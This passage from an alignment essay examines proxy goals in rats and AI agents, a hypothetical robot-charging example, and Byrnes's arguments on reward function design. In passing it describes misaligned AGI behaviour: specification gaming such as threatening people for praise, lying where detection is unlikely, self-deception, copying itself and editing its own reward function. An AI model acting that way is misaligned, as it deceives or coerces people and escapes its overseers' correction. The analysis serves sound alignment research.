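With a perfect adversary, an agent that came within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret could lose at most 0.01 in any mix of levels. Real adversaries have to estimate the best possible score, and one version used the best score that any agent had reached in that level during training. This estimate was too low in levels with surplus keys, where there were so few chests that agents rarely scored well even by luck. The adversary therefore passed over these levels, which mattered most. Training with the more flexible of two adversaries then did worse than ordinary training. With the true best scores, the same adversary worked in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the proxy from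 the reward. An overseer who judged an AGI against the AGI's own past successes could make the same mistake and never notice a proxy that had always held the AGI back.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a useless key also systematically influenced the behaviour of a language-model agent in a grid world with no door. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It could have learned this from text about games, without any reward, so the result may reflect a mistaken expectation about what keys are for rather than a value attached to keys.

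The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case closer to the green tick, in which training on human feedback may reward a language model for looking correct when it has not done the task. Developers can also reward each step of a model's reasoning, but the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would detect a model pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

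None of this work directly tests whether a cue can become an end in itself for an artificial agent. To find out, researchers would need a devaluation test like the one Parkinson and colleagues gave rats.

### What carries over from rats

Rats and artificial agents can both be drawn to something that merely accompanied a reward. Proxy goals therefore aren't peculiar to animal brains, and we should expect them in a brain-like AGI too. The comparison is much weaker evidence about what happens to a proxy goal after it forms.

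A rat keeps learning during testing, so when it goes on pressing a lever that no longer brings food, its persistence needs explaining. Most artificial agents stop learning once training ends, so their proxy goals persist because nothing can change them. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so each useless key could weaken its interest in keys. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels came to pursue the coin correctly. However, that agent received no information about reward in those levels, so it was not undergoing extinction.

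Researchers could study extinction by continuing to train an agent from the keys-and-chests environment in mazes with surplus keys. Once it stopped collecting useless keys, they could change the colour of the walls. If it started collecting them again, the network would have stored an exception for one setting, as PVLV does.

Langosco's agents also lacked drives. They received one kind of reward, and its value stayed the same however many coins they collected. They had no separate stores of value for different rewards, so the experiments had no equivalent of feeding a rat until it is full or depriving it of salt. The agents also did not plan. Their networks chose each move from the current image of the game, with no memory of earlier images, so the experiments did not test premise 4.

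Some artificial agents propose targets for themselves and then plan how to reach them. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an evaluator that can reject bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization in such agents. Such an evaluator would help an AGI only if it had not learned to value the same proxies as the part that proposed the targets.

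The part of Premise 5 about acquiring proxies is therefore well supported. Whether an engineered system would keep its proxies as rats do, or plan how to obtain them, depends on how its builders design it to store value and connect that value to drives.

### A robot and a blue light

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers. A robot works in four buildings and has a drive to keep its battery charged. Its reward function gives it up to 1 for the energy it takes in. When a blue light comes on above a charging dock, driving there gets the robot charged 90% of the time. The drive carries a penalty of 0.2 for time and effort. The battery was always low during training, so any design that assigns the light a value starts it at 0.9.

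We can compare four designs:

- **One cached value.** The robot stores a single number for the light and uses it everywhere.
- **PVLV.** The light activates neurons that represent charge, as in the 2020 model. When charge stops coming, the robot stores an exception for the building it is in.
- **PVLV with a drive.** The robot also multiplies the light's value by its current need for charge, from 0 to 1.
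- **Planner.** The robot gives the light no value and scores each action only by the charge it predicts.

Suppose that in the first three designs, the light loses a tenth of its remaining value, either everywhere or in one building, each time it appears without charge. We then make one change at a time.

| Change | One cached value | PVLV | PVLV with a drive | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is always full | 15 wasted trips | 60 wasted trips | None | None |
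| The light stops predicting charge in one building | Wasted trips continue | 15 wasted trips | 15 wasted trips | 2 wasted trips |
| The robot can switch on the light | 28 useless lights | 112 useless lights | 112, all while the battery is low | None |

In the first case, an engineer connects the robot to a permanent power supply. The robot with one cached value keeps driving to the light for 15 trips, until the light's cached value falls below the penalty for the trip (0.9 × 0.9^15 = 0.19). The PVLV robot has to learn to stop separately in each of the four buildings. The other two designs immediately take into account that a full battery can't take in energy, so they stop driving to the light. If the engineer later removed the power supply, these two would return to the light at once, but the robot with one cached value would ignore the light even though it now needed it.

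In the second case, the battery is low again and a charger breaks, but its light still comes on. If a quarter of the lights the robot sees are in that building, a single cached value settles at about 0.68 (0.75 × 0.9), still well above 0.2, so the robot keeps driving to the broken charger. Both PVLV robots clearly do better here because their exceptions are separate. They stop after 15 trips and still use the other chargers.

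The planner can stop making the trip even sooner if its model includes the possibility that chargers break. If it initially assigns a 5% probability to this charger being broken, and a working charger fails 10% of the time, one failure raises that probability to 34% and a second raises it to 84%. The expected charge is then 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.14, and the trip is no longer worth making.

In the third case, the robot can switch on the light itself, at a penalty of 0.05, but doing so brings no charge. A robot that uses the light's stored value to judge this action will switch on the light 28 times before the value falls below 0.05. Any genuine charge in between would restore some of the value and prolong the habit. After 15 useless lights, the robot would also stop driving to genuine ones and might run out of power. Adding a drive confines the habit to times when the battery is low, which is when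 the robot most needs to charge.

The planner avoids this as long as its model correctly represents that the light doesn't cause charging. If the model instead gave even odds that it did, the planner would switch the light on twice, get no charge, and stop trying.

The light is not yet a terminal goal in any of these designs. It would become one if the robot used the stored value to score futures it had only imagined. A robot like that might order more blue lights and install them around the building.

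### Design choices and their costs

The planner does best in the table, but planning takes a lot of computation. A robot that has five possible actions at each step and looks 20 steps ahead has about 95 trillion sequences to compare (5^20). It could look only a few steps ahead, or use stored values to judge where its plans end, which reintroduces proxies. Singh and colleagues, cited by Langosco and colleagues, found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they learn from a proxy. Builders who removed every proxy might therefore build a less capable system.

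A planner that scores plans only by predicted reward also inherits every mistake in the reward function. If the function counts energy taken in, the robot might unplug other machines to get more energy. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this specification gaming, as when an AGI threatens people until they praise it. Continued learning makes specification gaming more likely.

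Stopping the updates would help, but the builders may not be able to predict which desires the agent would be left with. If an agent follows its reward function exactly, we can at least reason about its behavior by reading the function. Byrnes points out that if an agent's desires stop changing early, they may depend on the order in which it learned things, or even on the random numbers that started its training. The preference for yellow gems over red lines is a small example of a goal that nobody could have read from the reward function.

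Linking each cue's value to a drive makes unwanted proxies easier to turn off, if the builders know which drive supports them. But it also means that behaviour can change suddenly when a drive reaches a new level, as it did in the salt-deprived rats. Builders would have to test the robot with its battery at every level, including levels it might never reach in normal use. Ten drives with only three levels each would give 59,049 combinations (3^10) to test.

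Builders also have to decide how widely a correction applies. A compromise between applying it everywhere and applying it in only one building is to let it spread to similar places. But the robot then has to measure similarity, and a mistake could leave a proxy goal in place or erase a useful value.

More varied training avoids some of these problems by preventing proxies from forming. This is easy in a simulated maze, where an adversary can generate thousands of levels, but the reward must be correct in every strange level it generates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that it may not hold in practice. Builders also cannot safely train an AGI on every case. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes notes that once an AGI has copied itself elsewhere or edited its own reward function, it is too late to correct its values.

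Proxies last longest if learned predictions can act as rewards. Byrnes gives the example of a fear of spiders. The thought of a spider triggers arousal, which the brain treats as confirmation that the arousal was warranted, so even thousands of harmless encounters may not cure the fear. If an AGI's prediction of praise could set off the same internal reward as praise itself, a green tick that predicts praise could sustain its own value in the same way. Builders could prevent this by letting only direct measurements of praise count as reward, but they would then lose a way of making good values last.

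### Proxies worth keeping

A lasting proxy can be desirable. Parents may use praise and punishment to teach a child to be honest, but they hope that the child will eventually be honest without either. A designer might likewise want an AI to care about honesty or people's welfare for their own sake. The premises about unwanted proxies would then also describe a way to instill goals that the designer wants.

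People protect learned values that they approve of, as Byrnes does by avoiding cigarettes. He points out that some people with an alcohol addiction take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes their own rewards to match what they value. We usually admire this in people, but the programmer of an AGI's reward function would be less pleased if the AGI edited that function, unless it was protecting good values.

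In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls for research into which reward functions, if any, would make an AGI care about people's welfare for its own sake. He complains that reinforcement learning textbooks spend a few paragraphs on choosing a reward function and hundreds of pages on maximising it. Yet a tiny change to the function can reverse what a system learns. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero would become extremely good at losing if programmers rewarded it for doing so.

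He uses lying to show why the choice is hard. A programmer may intend to penalise lies, but can penalise only those that someone detects. Suppose each lie gains an AGI 0.2, each detected lie brings a penalty of 1, and people detect 30% of its lies. Lying is then worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average. An AGI with one cached value for lying, the crude design that kept sending the robot to a broken charger, would therefore be honest everywhere. If it could instead learn a separate value for situations where nobody can check, lying there would be worth 0.2, and it would lie.

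Byrnes looks to human social drives for a better solution. A fixed circuit can detect a spider in view, but not one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, closing your eyes would end the feeling, and you would learn not to worry about hidden spiders. Byrnes proposes that learned predictions feed into the brain's rewards, so that merely believing a spider is nearby feels bad. He thinks sympathy for a friend who is far away works the same way. An AGI built like this might feel bad about a lie that nobody would discover, but it could also form the self-confirming proxies that a stricter design would prevent.

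Even if designers want an AGI to form a proxy goal, it could form the wrong one. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream, but can't tell from that choice whether she enjoys vegetables or wants something they lead to. An AGI that learned to value people's welfare by watching them could easily come to value for its own sake something they want only as a means.

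If the builders instead gave the AGI's concept of human flourishing a high value directly, as Herd and Byrnes have suggested, the AGI might just convince itself that people were flourishing. Byrnes rejects this worry in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, because the AGI would use its present values to judge the idea of deceiving itself. Someone who loved the moon and learned of a plot to blow it up would not persuade themselves that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. But people do deceive themselves about things they care about, so he may be too confident.

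Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since he proposed it in 2023, mainly because concepts change as an agent learns. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits part of our concept of helping and conflicts with the rest. A person thinking about such a case would keep consulting their social instincts, while an AGI without them would have only its stored associations. One reader replied that people learn much of their morality from culture, since most societies accepted slavery even when they saw the suffering it caused every day, and that an AGI could learn from culture too. If so, an AGI might learn the wanted values without a special reward function, but it would also learn the culture's moral errors.

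In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries about two risks of giving an AGI human-like drives. The first is that the AGI might care about the wrong set of beings. The second is that people may be honest and helpful partly because others are powerful enough to respond when they aren't, and an AGI much more powerful than the people around it would not face that check.

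Builders could use extinction to find out whether an AGI valued honesty for its own sake. They would stop penalising its lies, make sure it knew this, and see whether it stayed honest. But if it were still learning, every profitable lie it told during the test would weaken the honesty they were trying to measure.
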